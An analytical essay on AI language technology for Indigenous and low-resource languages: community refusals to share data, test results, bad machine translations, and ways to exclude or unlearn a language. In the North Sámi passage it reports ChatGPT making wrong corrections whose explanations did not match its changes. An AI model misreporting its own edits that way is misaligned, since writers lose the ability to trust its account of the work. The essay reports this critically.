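Nearly all the benefit of the book came from its example sentences. When the team added the grammatical labels that linguists write under each example, the examples without the rest of the book scored 33.7 for translation into Kalamang, within a point of the whole book. A small translation model fine-tuned on the same sentences did about as well as Gemini with the book, at far lower cost.

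These scores don't show whether a Kalamang speaker would understand the translations. Aycock and colleagues could not feasibly recruit proficient speakers, and none of the researchers speaks the language. But the best models of late 2026 are much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash and may get more out of grammatical explanations, so the scores are probably closer to the minimum than the maximum that these newer models could achieve.

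Aycock and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. Linguists wrote most of these books with the help of speakers, who agreed to have their language described, often decades before anyone could have asked them about its use in chatbots. A community that wants to limit what models can learn from such books has most reason to protect translated sentences and word lists, which help a model more than a technical account of verb endings does.

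### Training text made by machine

A developer with too little real text in a language can produce more, usually by translating English text into the language and training on the result. The Waikato researchers wanted their model to answer questions in Māori but had no good set of Māori questions and answers, so they ran about 30% of an English set through Google Translate. They also took theses written in Māori and treated each sentence as a question and the next sentence as its answer. A native speaker told them that such machine translation tends to be poor, and the model trained on this mixture was unreliable.

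Another experiment in the same report went much better. The team trained a model to restore missing macrons in Māori text. They used a program to strip the macrons from correct text, then trained the model to turn the stripped version back into the original. It performed reasonably well after training on a file of about 52 megabytes.

The main difference from the macron experiment is that a machine produced the correct answers in the translated text, so the new model learned the translator's mistakes. In the macron experiment, people had written every correct answer, and the machine only damaged the questions. Better machine translators will make translated text more useful for a language like Māori, but they can't supply an idiom or a place name that was missing from their own training data. The method also can't be used for a language that has no machine translator.

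### How good are the models now?

Two statements seem to conflict. The IEEE Spectrum article that Pam reposted in May 2026 says ChatGPT answers questions fluently in standard Māori. In June, Pine and the council wrote that, to their knowledge, English-level quality in almost every AI technology is "currently not technically feasible for any Indigenous language".

Both claims could be right, because a chatbot might write correct schoolbook Māori and still explain a tenancy agreement less accurately in Māori than in English. Māori also has much more public text than most Indigenous languages, so we can't infer much about how well a chatbot handles Makah from how well it handles Māori. The council's claim is more likely to be proved wrong, because it concerns what developers could achieve, and models have improved very quickly.

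The most awkward evidence for the council comes from Meta's speech recogniser. Keren and colleagues report an average character error rate of 2.0% for 83 Amazonian languages, 4.8% for 42 North American languages and 9.1% for 209 Indo-European languages, the family that includes English. At face value, the system transcribes Amazonian languages more accurately than Indo-European ones.

The likely explanation is that most small languages get an easier test. Their test recordings come from the same scripture readings as the training data, usually with one careful reader and a familiar style, while more widely spoken languages are also tested on noisier and more varied recordings. A low error rate on scripture readings is a real achievement, but it doesn't mean that the system can follow everyday conversation.

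Results also depend on the task. Chatbots already wrote good Māori in 2024, though Jones of Te Hiku complained to Scoop that year that OpenAI's and Google's tools pronounced it badly. Correcting other people's grammar is a stricter test than chatting, because the model has to recognise what a good writer would avoid. *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages* (Pirinen and Wiechetek, 2025) tested language models on this task in North Sámi and found limits as well as possibilities. Developers have long considered hand-written rules the best method for it.

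A fairer test would be to give one model the same tasks in English and in an Indigenous language, and have fluent speakers mark both sets of answers. The gap in quality would probably be small for a letter in standard Māori and large for a phone call in a dialect.

### What the missing recordings would add

To find out how much a refusal affects a model's performance, a developer would train the model twice, with and without the withheld data, and compare the results. Keren and colleagues ran similar experiments for another purpose. They left one collection of recordings out of training at a time and tested the model on that collection. They also trained a model on the scripture recordings alone. The table gives the percentage of characters the models got wrong.

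| Test recordings | Trained on scripture only | Trained on everything except this collection | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| FLEURS | 35.7 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| Common Voice | 43.4 | 33.5 | 19.6 |
| New spontaneous speech, 13 languages | not tested | 39.5 | 11.5 |

The scripture model had trained on every language in the first three tests, but it made about two to three times as many errors as the model trained on everything. Training on scripture can therefore add a language to a system without making the system very useful for ordinary speech.

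The 13 languages in the last row come closest to showing what a refusal would do. The system already covered them from other sources, as Whisper covers Māori. Without the new recordings of natural speech, it got almost four characters in ten wrong, which would make most transcripts useless. With them, it got about one in nine wrong. If these 13 communities had withheld their recordings, their languages would still have been listed as covered, but the model would have handled everyday speech very badly.

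The comparison is a flawed measure of refusal because the collections differ in microphones and recording conditions as well as in speech. It also doesn't separate the benefit of what is special about a collection from the benefit of having more data. A company that can't buy an archive might get most of the same improvement by paying other speakers.

Te Hiku could separate the two without sharing its data by training three copies of an open model on its own computers. The first would use only public Māori recordings, the second would add 500 hours from the archive, and the third would instead add 500 hours of everyday speech from paid volunteers. Suppose, using invented figures, that their word error rates on elders' speech were 30%, 12% and 20%. Adding the archive would then lower the error rate by 18 percentage points (30 − 12). But a company could get 10 of those points by recruiting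 paid volunteers (30 − 20), so refusing to share the archive would withhold only the other 8. The actual figures would surely differ between elders, younger speakers and dialects, so the station should score each group separately.

No outsider can run the same experiment on ChatGPT's ability in Māori, because that would require retraining the model without the Māori text. OpenAI could run it on a smaller model.

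### What a refusal still controls

Pronunciation is the clearest case. Written Māori doesn't record how an elder in the Far North says "wh", so a developer needs recordings to learn it. Recorded scripture helps only if the reader speaks the way the community wants, and the Bible publisher chooses the reader.

Data on a dialect that people mostly speak and seldom write is also hard for an outsider to collect without the speakers' help. Meta's scripture data does include two dialects of Poqomchi', a Mayan language, but only because someone had recorded the New Testament in both.

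Withholding works best for unpublished knowledge. Transfer from other languages cannot give a model a family's story that nobody has published. A chatbot may invent a story in its place, but the real one stays private. A community that mainly wants to protect ceremonies or genealogies can therefore get most of what it wants by keeping them offline, even if chatbots speak its language well.

The community also has much of the authority to judge whether a model is any good. Pratap and colleagues did not require listeners to speak the language of the synthetic voices they rated, except for English. A listener who doesn't speak the language can tell whether a voice sounds clear and natural, but not whether it says the right words. To check the words, the team had a speech recogniser transcribe the voices, and 85% of the 1,107 languages passed, with no more than one character in twenty wrong.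 But the team had trained the recogniser on the same scripture recordings as the voices. If a language's spelling doesn't mark tone, for instance, a voice could get the tones wrong and still pass.

Developers who have no speakers to check their data can even mistake one language for another. Keren and colleagues paid individual proficient speakers to check small samples of the new recordings in 206 languages, and the checks found wrong language labels in 20 of those languages. A community's refusal to help with testing therefore works only as long as few of its members accept such work, and in a large community some usually will.

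How much withholding data helps depends on the language and the reason for refusing. Māori has so much public text that withholding can no longer keep the language out of chatbots, but it still affects how well outside models handle native speech. That suits Te Hiku, which cares a great deal about quality. Poor transcription doesn't protect Sinti who fear surveillance, because a rough transcript may be enough to reveal what they are talking about. They needed to keep Sinte Romani out of speech recognisers altogether, and the scripture recording has probably made that impossible.

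The Keiwa of San Ramón is at the other extreme. The community has stopped writing it, and Debenport publishes none of its words, so an outside developer would have very little to start from. Here the community's refusal can still determine whether a model exists, though a leak could undo much of its effect. In the Kalamang experiment, a word list alone raised the score for translating into Kalamang from 11 to 29, and translated sentences raised it further. San Ramón's dictionary contained both, so by setting it aside the community withheld the material that would probably have been most useful to a developer.

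## Does a model help or harm the language it covers?

Developers can model many languages without anyone's permission, so it matters how the models affect those languages. A poor model can fill the web with nonsense, mislead learners and spoil the text on which later models train, although people who want AI to cover every language usually assume that speakers will benefit. Evidence of harm is easier to find than evidence of benefit, partly because a fluent speaker can spot a nonsense sentence in seconds, while it could take years to find out whether a tool has led more people to speak a language.

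### What a model of South Sámi learns from

South Sámi is an Indigenous language of Norway and Sweden. About 2,000 people are ethnically South Sámi, and 300 to 500 people speak the language. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues build Sámi language tools at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, and one of the group is a native speaker of South Sámi. In *The Ethical Question* (2024), they use the language to show what goes wrong when developers treat a small language like a large one.

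The university's collection of South Sámi text comes to about two million words. Icelandic has 2.7 billion, and the team knows of no usable large language model built on less text than that. Much of the South Sámi text is also unreliable. A survey found spelling errors in 9.02% of its words, or nearly two per 20-word sentence on average, compared with 0.65% in Icelandic.

South Sámi writing often follows Norwegian or Swedish. Its writers have had little chance to do better, since the language got its written standard only in the 1970s and most of them learned to write it at school in a few hours a week. The idiomatic way to say "I have red trousers" is literally "mine are red trousers", but people also use a verb meaning "own" and copy the Scandinavian sentence word for word. A model learns whatever is frequent in its training text, so it may well reproduce the copied version, and a learner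 who trusts the model will take it for good South Sámi.

Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, but a poor one for many of these languages. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a finding that only 7 of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the far north had native speakers among their authors.

Larger web collections have similar problems. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports a manual check of random samples from its own data in 22 languages. In most of them, no more than about 3% of documents were in the wrong language, but the figure was 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 31% for Asturian, a language of northern Spain. On average, about 10% of documents read unnaturally, and in some languages up to 30% did. All the pages were crawled between 2012 and 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT could have written them. Developers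 were therefore already training on bad text before chatbots made it much easier to produce more.

### A translation that reversed the news

In October 2023, Wiechetek and colleagues used a machine translator from the University of Tartu in Estonia to translate a Guardian article into South Sámi. The article was about a protest in Oslo, where campaigners had blocked a main road to demand the demolition of two wind farms that the Norwegian government had described as a violation of human rights. In the translation, the word for the road was partly nonsense, the demand was missing, and the government seemed to be accusing others of violating human rights. A reader could tell that something had happened in Oslo involving Indigenous people and wind power, but would get the main point backwards.

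A single article doesn't show how good the translator usually is, and today's systems are probably better. South Sámi speakers can generally read the news in Norwegian or Swedish too, so they can compare the translation with the original. The authors worry more about people who publish machine translations without checking them. South Sámi is an official language in 14 municipalities, and an official who doesn't speak it might easily be tempted to put a machine translation on the municipal website.

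### How machine-written text feeds back into models

Suppose somebody uses a chatbot to publish 1,000 web pages in South Sámi, each 500 words long. This would add half a million words to the existing two million, so the machine-written share would be

0.5 / (2 + 0.5) = 20%

Finnish has about 14,100 million words of collected text, so the same half a million words would make up

0.5 / (14,100 + 0.5) = 0.0035%

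The table repeats the calculation for other languages, using the text collection sizes that Wiechetek and colleagues report. Kven is a minority language of northern Norway, and Lovari is a variety of Romani.

| Language | Existing text (million words) | Machine-written share after adding 0.5 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Lovari Romani | 0.05 | 91% |
| Kven | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lule Sámi | 1.18 | 30% |
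| South Sámi | 2 | 20% |
| Inari Sámi | 3.16 | 14% |
| North Sámi | 35 | 1.4% |
| Icelandic | 2,700 | 0.02% |
| Finnish | 14,100 | 0.0035% |

To see what this does to the next model, suppose that people write the idiomatic "mine are red trousers" 40% of the time and the copied version 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.) A model that favours the more common form might write the idiomatic one only 10% of the time. After the first half a million machine-written words, the idiomatic form's share of all the text falls to

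(2 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%) / 2.5 = 34%

After another half a million words, the idiomatic form's share falls to 30%. The speakers haven't changed how they talk, but the idiomatic form is now rarer in the text used to train the next model and in the search results a learner checks to see which version people use. In Finnish, the share would stay at almost exactly 40%.

"Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety when models train on other models' output. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it threatens small languages most, because their words and viewpoints are already rare in the data. They cite a theoretical model in which cutting a system's error to a tenth normally takes ten times as much data, but takes a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is machine-made. A community whose texts total two million words can't supply even the tenfold increase.

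The evidence for this feedback loop is weaker than the argument for it. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the most catastrophic failures often come from unrealistic experiments that replace human data with machine-made data, whereas human text remains on the real web. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that small distortions can build up unnoticed over several rounds of training, but says the consequences for language are underexplored.

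It's also unclear how much of the text in any small language is machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 AI-written or AI-edited text was 12.7 percentage points less common on bilingual pages than on English-only ones. But AI detectors work unevenly across languages, so the paper's estimate for non-English pages does not describe any particular language.

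Machine-written text could improve a collection in some ways. If a future model spells South Sámi according to the standard, its output will contain fewer spelling mistakes than the human text does. But that output would still spread the model's own idiom and could not record how people speak.

Developers can protect their models from machine-made text by using only text from before chatbots existed, or text that speakers have checked. Automatic filters are riskier. Jarvis and colleagues warn that they may remove authentic but unusual language and leave the machine-made text in. Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning*, fear that people will no longer be able to trust online texts as a source of authentic Indigenous language. If that happens, a community's archive of human speech and writing, and its power to refuse access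 to that archive, will become more valuable.

### Correcting grammar in North Sámi

A model can mislead a writer even if nobody publishes its output. Pirinen and Wiechetek asked ChatGPT to correct 101 North Sámi sentences and compared it with GramDivvun, a grammar checker that follows rules written by linguists. They measured precision (the share of a system's corrections that were right) and recall (the share of real errors it corrected properly).

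| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GramDivvun | 58% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% |

In a text with 100 errors, ChatGPT would fix about 13 and make about 63 wrong corrections. GramDivvun would fix 60 and make about 43 wrong corrections. One of ChatGPT's corrections was a word that doesn't exist, and another changed "manuscripts" to "children". Its explanations sometimes didn't match the changes it made.

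An expert could ignore the bad advice, but the people who most need a grammar checker are those who speak North Sámi better than they write it. The authors think that an unreliable checker makes these writers less confident, and that confidence matters a good deal in reviving a language. This is plausible, but they tested sentences and did not study the effect on writers.

The comparison may also favour GramDivvun. Both authors work for Divvun, the group that makes it, and they chose which types of error to test. They note that ChatGPT had changed drastically even before they finished the paper, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well a new model will do, though it is a good reason to test one before recommending it to writers.

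Later tests show how hard it is to generalise. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) includes ratings of text written by several models. In Bambara, a language of Mali, raters judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text grammatical 82% of the time and GPT-4o's 20%. In Hausa, GPT-4o was ahead by 59% to 38%. Both models are now old, but a developer who had tested only one of these languages would have chosen the wrong model for the other.

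Using another AI model as the judge doesn't solve this. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared AI judges with three native speakers of Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia, on 100 texts by six models. The AI judges rated the language of a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, slightly higher than that of the newer YandexGPT (2.66 to 2.56 out of 5). The native speakers rated YandexGPT much higher (3.82 to 2.33). This small sample suggests that developers still need speakers to tell whether a model writes fluently.

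### The Alaska disaster notices

After Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered its instructions for claiming aid to be translated into two Alaska Native languages, Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. Speakers could not understand the translations. The supposed Yup'ik version of one English news release replaced "State News Desk" with words meaning "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain".

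Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council list this among the harms of AI and describe the notices as "believed to be AI-translated". But the report they cite, *Lost in translation* (2023) by the regional public radio station KYUK, does not mention AI. The linguist Gary Holton told the station that whoever wrote the Yup'ik notices had copied whole phrases from a 1940s Soviet collection of folklore from the Russian Far East. At least one "Iñupiaq" brochure used the script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either. A Californian translation company had charged FEMA $27,800 for the work, and its chief executive declined to explain the mistakes.

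The phrases in the FEMA notices were copied from one old book, which looks more like the work of a careless or dishonest person than of a translation program, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI harms languages, but better evidence of what happens when nobody checks a text before publishing it. One FEMA spokesperson suspected from the start that something was wrong, because the Iñupiaq looked "like, hieroglyphic", but the notices still went to radio stations and newspapers.

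Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former federal official, told KYUK that the notices amounted to denying people services. But a FEMA spokesperson said nobody had missed out on aid because of the errors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Skinny polar bears FEMA aid instructions confound Alaska Natives*, which also reports that the agency fired the company.

AI may help translate future notices. KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (2025) reports that FEMA changed its policies after a civil rights investigation into the 2022 notices. After another typhoon in 2025, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators was hiring Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers for disaster work. FEMA would not say whether it was using the company.

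### The false Cree books

AI is much more likely to be to blame in the case of *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, a book that Amazon sold under the name Thomas Bear. Plains Cree is an Indigenous language of Canada. Kevin Lewis, who teaches it, looked at a sample for *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, an article by the Indigenous broadcaster APTN News, and found most of the words mistranslated or invented. Lewis also said that Cree doesn't fully have adjectives, so the book's subject was itself doubtful. APTN could find no trace of a Cree expert called Thomas Bear.

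Arppe (2024), in *AI*, a University of Alberta technical report, checked sample entries from the series. Five of eight verbs and three of seven nouns were entirely wrong. The entry for "time" gave "amisk", which means "beaver". Arppe then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar gibberish. It translated "mīcisow" as "to eat" in one answer, which is about right, and as "good" in another.

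This resemblance, the missing author and three AI detectors that rated the book's introduction 100% AI-generated are strong evidence that AI wrote the book, but not conclusive, because such detectors make mistakes. Arppe at first feared that someone had scraped the university's Cree dictionary, but found no sign of direct copying. A forger with a good dictionary would probably have produced a better book. Keeping good data away from models doesn't stop people from selling fakes, and it may make the fakes worse.

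The books cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars, and it isn't known how many learners bought them. The adjectives book had only three reviews, all of which called it a scam, but a beginner with no Cree-speaking relatives would be much less likely to recognise it as one. Amazon removed the book and several others after APTN News contacted the company, but a similar Ojibwe series disappeared and then came back under new listings.

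### The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is Greenland's official language and has about 60,000 speakers, well over a hundred times as many as South Sámi. But only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. In September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the site. In its reasons, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee said that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine translators, more recently including Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator had been monitoring and deleting such text.

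Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes Kenneth Wehr's attempt to rescue the site. He found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were wrong or unreadable.

Machine translation was only part of the reason for the closure. The committee also cited the lack of a community of editors and an apparently negative attitude towards the site in Greenland. The case suggests that even a language with tens of thousands of speakers is vulnerable to bad machine text if hardly any of them edit the sites where it appears. The closure removes one source of bad Greenlandic for later models, although copies probably survive in older training sets.

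### Evidence of benefit

Many speakers want these tools despite such failures. Wiechetek and colleagues report that text generation and machine translation are high on the wish lists of the Indigenous communities they have worked with.

The case for transcription is probably the strongest, because a good speech recogniser can save scarce transcribers much of the typing, as Te Hiku's does for Māori. Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a recogniser for SENĆOŦEN, a language of British Columbia, built with four hours of recordings. Cross-lingual transfer from large speech models gave the best results. The researchers hope that faster transcription will help teachers turn recordings into lessons, but they measured the recogniser's accuracy and not the number or quality of lessons.

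The same software can caption broadcasts so learners can read along with fast speech. Captions carry more risk than an internal transcript, though, because viewers will read any uncorrected mistakes.

Synthetic voices can read any text aloud for learners. *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) presents voices for three Indigenous languages of North America and calls the technology a "potential tool" for teaching. The benefit is far more certain for a disabled person who can't speak her language aloud without such a voice, and it is clear without a study of the whole community.

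Pronunciation tools might help beginners who have no fluent speaker to correct them. The University of Auckland's planned tool for Māori will respond to a learner's speech in real time. Piata Allen, who co-leads the three-year project, says pronunciation is one of the biggest barriers for beginners. The project has no results yet.

The clearest record of everyday use is for an older technology. Over about 20 years, linguists at UiT have built spelling checkers and other Sámi tools from hand-written rules. Moshagen and colleagues report that translators, teachers and software companies use these tools widely. They are describing their own tools, but their account at least shows that people keep using software whose output they can trust. It is weak evidence of the benefits of language models, which work differently.

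No published study seems to have measured whether an AI model has led people to speak an Indigenous or endangered language more or learn it better. Papers on these tools mostly report error rates, which don't measure how much people use the language or how well they learn it.

A trial wouldn't be especially hard to design for Māori. Researchers could give a pronunciation app to a random half of 200 learners for three months while the rest waited. Fluent speakers who didn't know which learners had used the app would then score recordings of all 200. This trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers should also record how much time learners spend speaking Māori with other people, because an app could improve their pronunciation while replacing some of their conversation. South Sámi may not have 200 learners, so a trial there would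 have to follow fewer people for longer, and its result would be less certain.

### Who checks the output

The same model can help or harm a language depending on how people use it. Suppose an archive runs a 6,000-word interview through a speech recogniser that gets 10% of the words wrong. A fluent transcriber then has 600 words to correct instead of 6,000 to type. If the archive publishes the raw transcript instead, learners can't tell which 600 words are wrong, and a developer may later train a model on the errors.

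Translating out of a small language is also safer for the language than translating into it. A rough English version of a South Sámi article may misinform a reader, but it adds no bad South Sámi to the web. Wiechetek and colleagues accept the use of machine translation to give someone who knows only one language the gist of a text, as long as nobody redistributes the output unchecked.

Learners make up a larger share of a small language's speakers, so their mistakes matter more. If 50 people learned South Sámi mainly from a chatbot, they would equal at least a tenth of its current speakers, and some would teach the language to their children. A weak public chatbot could therefore easily be worse for South Sámi than none, because few people would catch its errors and nearly all its speakers can already use AI in Norwegian or Swedish. A weak model is more likely to be worth having in a language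 with millions of speakers who know no other language, and more people will notice its errors.

Pine and the council ask companies how they avoid releasing models that perform badly in Indigenous languages, and whether qualified speakers review the models first. Such reviews take time from the few people who can do them, who are also needed for other work on their languages. Pirinen and Wiechetek imagine having only one North Sámi computational linguist, who could write grammar rules, mark up errors in texts or give feedback to a chatbot. In 2025 they thought writing rules was still the best use of that person's time, but that this might soon change. A company that wants to cover North Sámi could pay to train a second linguist.

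## What a deployed system should do with an excluded language

A company that decides to respect a community's refusal still has to choose what its system does when somebody uses the language. Developers trained chatbots and speech recognisers on Māori from the web without asking, and they can't easily remove the language from those models. But the developer of a hosted service can control how the system responds.

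### Five policies

Suppose somebody writes to a chatbot in an excluded language to ask how to dispute an electricity bill. The developer could choose among five policies:

- Full effort: the system answers in the language as well as it can, with no comment on quality or permission.
- Graceful degradation: it answers in the language but states its limits, for example that it often gets verb endings wrong.
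- Understanding without producing: it reads the message and replies in English. It would also translate a letter out of the language, but wouldn't write one in it.
- Another shared language: it does only enough to recognise the language, then offers to help if the user asks again in a language the system covers.
- Declining: it openly refuses to work in the language, gives the reason, and points to the community's own tool if there is one.

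Which of these policies is stricter depends on what a community objects to. A system that understands a language but doesn't produce it keeps bad text off the web, so this policy suits a community that worries about quality. It is close to the worst choice for Sinti who fear surveillance, because they object to outsiders understanding them.

The shared language need not be English either. Cooper and colleagues interviewed researchers in Australia, who pointed out that many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities use Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol or Torres Strait Creole to deal with schools, clinics and employers. Some of the researchers urged technologists to work on those languages. A company could therefore help many of these people without modelling any of the 120 or so local languages still in use or under revival, though it would have to ask Kriol speakers what they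 wanted too.

### Being wrong and lacking permission

A developer might keep a system from using a language because the system is likely to make mistakes, or because the community has not agreed to it. The risk of mistakes becomes a weaker reason as models improve. It was a good reason to keep an early chatbot from writing Māori, but it is a fairly poor one now for ordinary prose. The lack of agreement remains just as strong a reason however good the model is. A perfect model of Keiwa would still go against San Ramón's decision to stop writing its language, and would do so more thoroughly than a bad model.

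Developers should therefore be clear about whether they are excluding a language because the model is inaccurate or because the community objects. If a company cites accuracy when it is actually respecting an objection, it will be unable to explain the exclusion once the model is good.

A simple rule shows how the two reasons combine. It is only an illustration, because nobody can measure these quantities precisely. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and acting without permission costs r whether the answer is right or wrong. Declining is worth 0. The expected value of answering is

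p − (1 − p) × c − r

which is positive if

p > (c + r) / (1 + c)

The table gives the chance of being right that the system needs to exceed before it should answer.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

At r = 1, no level of accuracy is enough, because p can't exceed 1. Acting without permission then does as much harm as a right answer does good, so even a perfect answer has no net benefit.

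Declining is worth more than 0 if the system can send the user somewhere better. If a referral to the community's own tool is worth 0.5, the threshold at c = 4 and r = 0 rises from 0.8 to 0.9. So a good community tool is a reason for an outside system to decline more often, even if nobody has objected to that system.

People who believe in a right to refuse will object to using r at all, because they think a right limits what others may do regardless of the benefits. If r is only weighed against the benefits, a company can always override a refusal by finding a sufficiently valuable use for the language, and the company would probably be the one choosing r.

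This seems right where a recognised body has clearly refused. The developer should first establish what the community allows, and apply the rule (with r = 0) only to that. A positive r makes more sense where the community's position is unclear, for instance where one organisation objects and others in the same community want the language covered.

### Recognising the language and knowing when to stop

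Every policy except full effort depends on recognising the language. The system will sometimes get this wrong because messages are short, people mix languages, and ordinary New Zealand English includes Māori words such as "whānau" (family).

When the excluded language is rare, even a good detector can end up flagging mostly messages in other languages. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 of every million messages to a chatbot are in the excluded language, and that a detector catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 messages. Roughly 91% of the people the system turns away would then be using some other language. Many of them would probably be speakers of a related language whose community never refused to be modelled. The obvious remedy is for the system to ask users which language they are writing in before it declines.

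A developer can have the system abstain when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of answering each of 600 questions correctly and a 60% chance on each of 400 harder ones. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts c points, and an abstention scores zero. With c = 4, a system that answers everything gets 810 right and 190 wrong on average, for a score of 810 − 4 × 190 = 50. If it abstains on the 400 harder questions, its average score rises to 570 − 4 × 30 = 450.

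Abstention works only if the confidence figures are accurate. If the system is right on just 75% of the 600 questions it rates at 95%, the score falls to 450 − 4 × 150 = −150, and the system would have done better to answer nothing. A developer can check the confidence figures only by having fluent speakers mark a sample of answers, and it won't have done this for most small languages.

### The proposal to ban Whisper's Māori token

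In reply to mmitchell's request to remove Māori from Whisper, another user suggested a way to stop the model from producing Māori transcripts. Whisper begins each transcript with a few hidden markers, or tokens, the second of which determines the transcript's language. The user proposed setting the probability of the Māori token to zero so that the model would never select it.

The model still has to select some language, however. The table shows what would happen to a recording of Māori speech, using invented probabilities.

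| Language token | Before | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Māori | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hawaiian | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| English | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Before the ban, the model selects Māori and transcribes the speech as Māori. After the ban, it selects Hawaiian, to which it had assigned a very low probability, and transcribes the same speech as if it were Hawaiian. The transcript comes with no warning of the error, so a user who speaks neither language might well publish it.

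This is a silent failure rather than a refusal. It may not even protect the speakers, because a reader could still recognise enough words to follow the subject.

Anyone can download Whisper, and each user would have to choose to apply the setting. Most who did would already want to respect the objection.

A developer could use the same probabilities to refuse openly. The program would stop whenever Māori is the most likely language and display a message that names the language, gives the reason and links to Te Hiku's transcription service. People running their own copies could still remove this check, but other users would know why the program had stopped.

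### Removing a language from a trained model

The surest way to remove a language is to retrain the model without it, though even a retrained model might learn some of the language from related ones. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible for large language models. Only OpenAI has the data needed to retrain Whisper. Researchers have therefore developed methods, called unlearning, that need less computation and alter a trained model or its behaviour to approximate the result of retraining.

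Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove one language at a time from Meta's Llama 3 8B, using questions in seven languages. When the activity of a neuron, one of the small units that carry information through the model, looks typical of the unwanted language, their first method shifts it towards what is typical of the languages to keep. This also damaged the model's ability in related languages.

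Their second method blocks questions without changing the model's neurons. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on questions in the unwanted language and drew a boundary around it. If a new question produces activity inside the boundary, the system stops and displays "Your query is not valid." For most of the skills they tested, which also included mathematics and programming, performance fell by more than 80% on the targeted skill and by less than 10% on the others.

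The second method is a form of declining, since the model keeps the language and a check blocks access to it. That makes it more honest than the token ban, but the message is badly worded for this purpose because it suggests to a Māori speaker that something is wrong with the question.

Other researchers have searched for the neurons that handle a particular language and switched them off. *CRANE* (2026) reports that this cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, with smaller changes in other languages. Guessing among the test's four possible answers would score 25%, so the model lost all of its limited measurable ability in Vietnamese.

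In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) studied 21 languages and found two problems with switching off a language's neurons. First, related languages share many of these neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish have 290 language-specific neurons in common, about three quarters of each language's total. Removing Māori this way might seriously damage the model's coverage of Cook Islands Māori, whose speakers may want it covered. Second, when the team suppressed the dominant language, the model fell back to the next most probable one, much as Whisper would without its Māori token.

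The team also tried to make the model answer in a chosen language by switching off one set of neurons and boosting another. Their best version worked 55% of the time and was less reliable for languages with little training data, which matter most here.

Changing a model's internals so that it understands a language but can't write it is just as hard. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes switching off 1,000 neurons that help Llama 3 8B move from its internal reasoning to the language of its output. The model then often produced gibberish, and only sometimes a sensible answer in another language such as English. A developer who wants a model to read a language without writing it would do better to instruct the model to reply in English and check the language of each reply before sending it.

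### Removing a text or a voice

A community may care more about a particular story or ceremony than about the language as a whole. Removing a model's knowledge of it is difficult because the model can often reach the same information through another language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested this with 174 combinations of language and script. Asking in a different language, or just requesting an answer in one, could bring back facts the model had seemingly forgotten. Unlearning a fact in every language does more damage to the model's other abilities, so they developed a way to choose a few languages in which unlearning carries over to the most others. This reduced the remaining access by 8% to 27% compared with a simpler way of choosing languages, but a good deal was still accessible.

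A model that has stopped giving out information often still retains it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models a set of facts in five languages, made them unlearn the facts, and then tried to undo the unlearning. A single adjustment to the model's internal activity recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. The researchers call this "superficial suppression".

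Newer methods may do better. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a model's last layers fails to erase a fact, while changing its first layers ruins its other languages. Its method targets layers in between that handle meaning regardless of language. After training on only three languages, the method removed facts across up to 12, and tests suggest that the facts were really gone. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) finds that a capability depends on a fairly small set of a model's components, which helps to remove it in a way that resists recovery. That paper concerns capabilities in general, so it is weaker evidence about languages.

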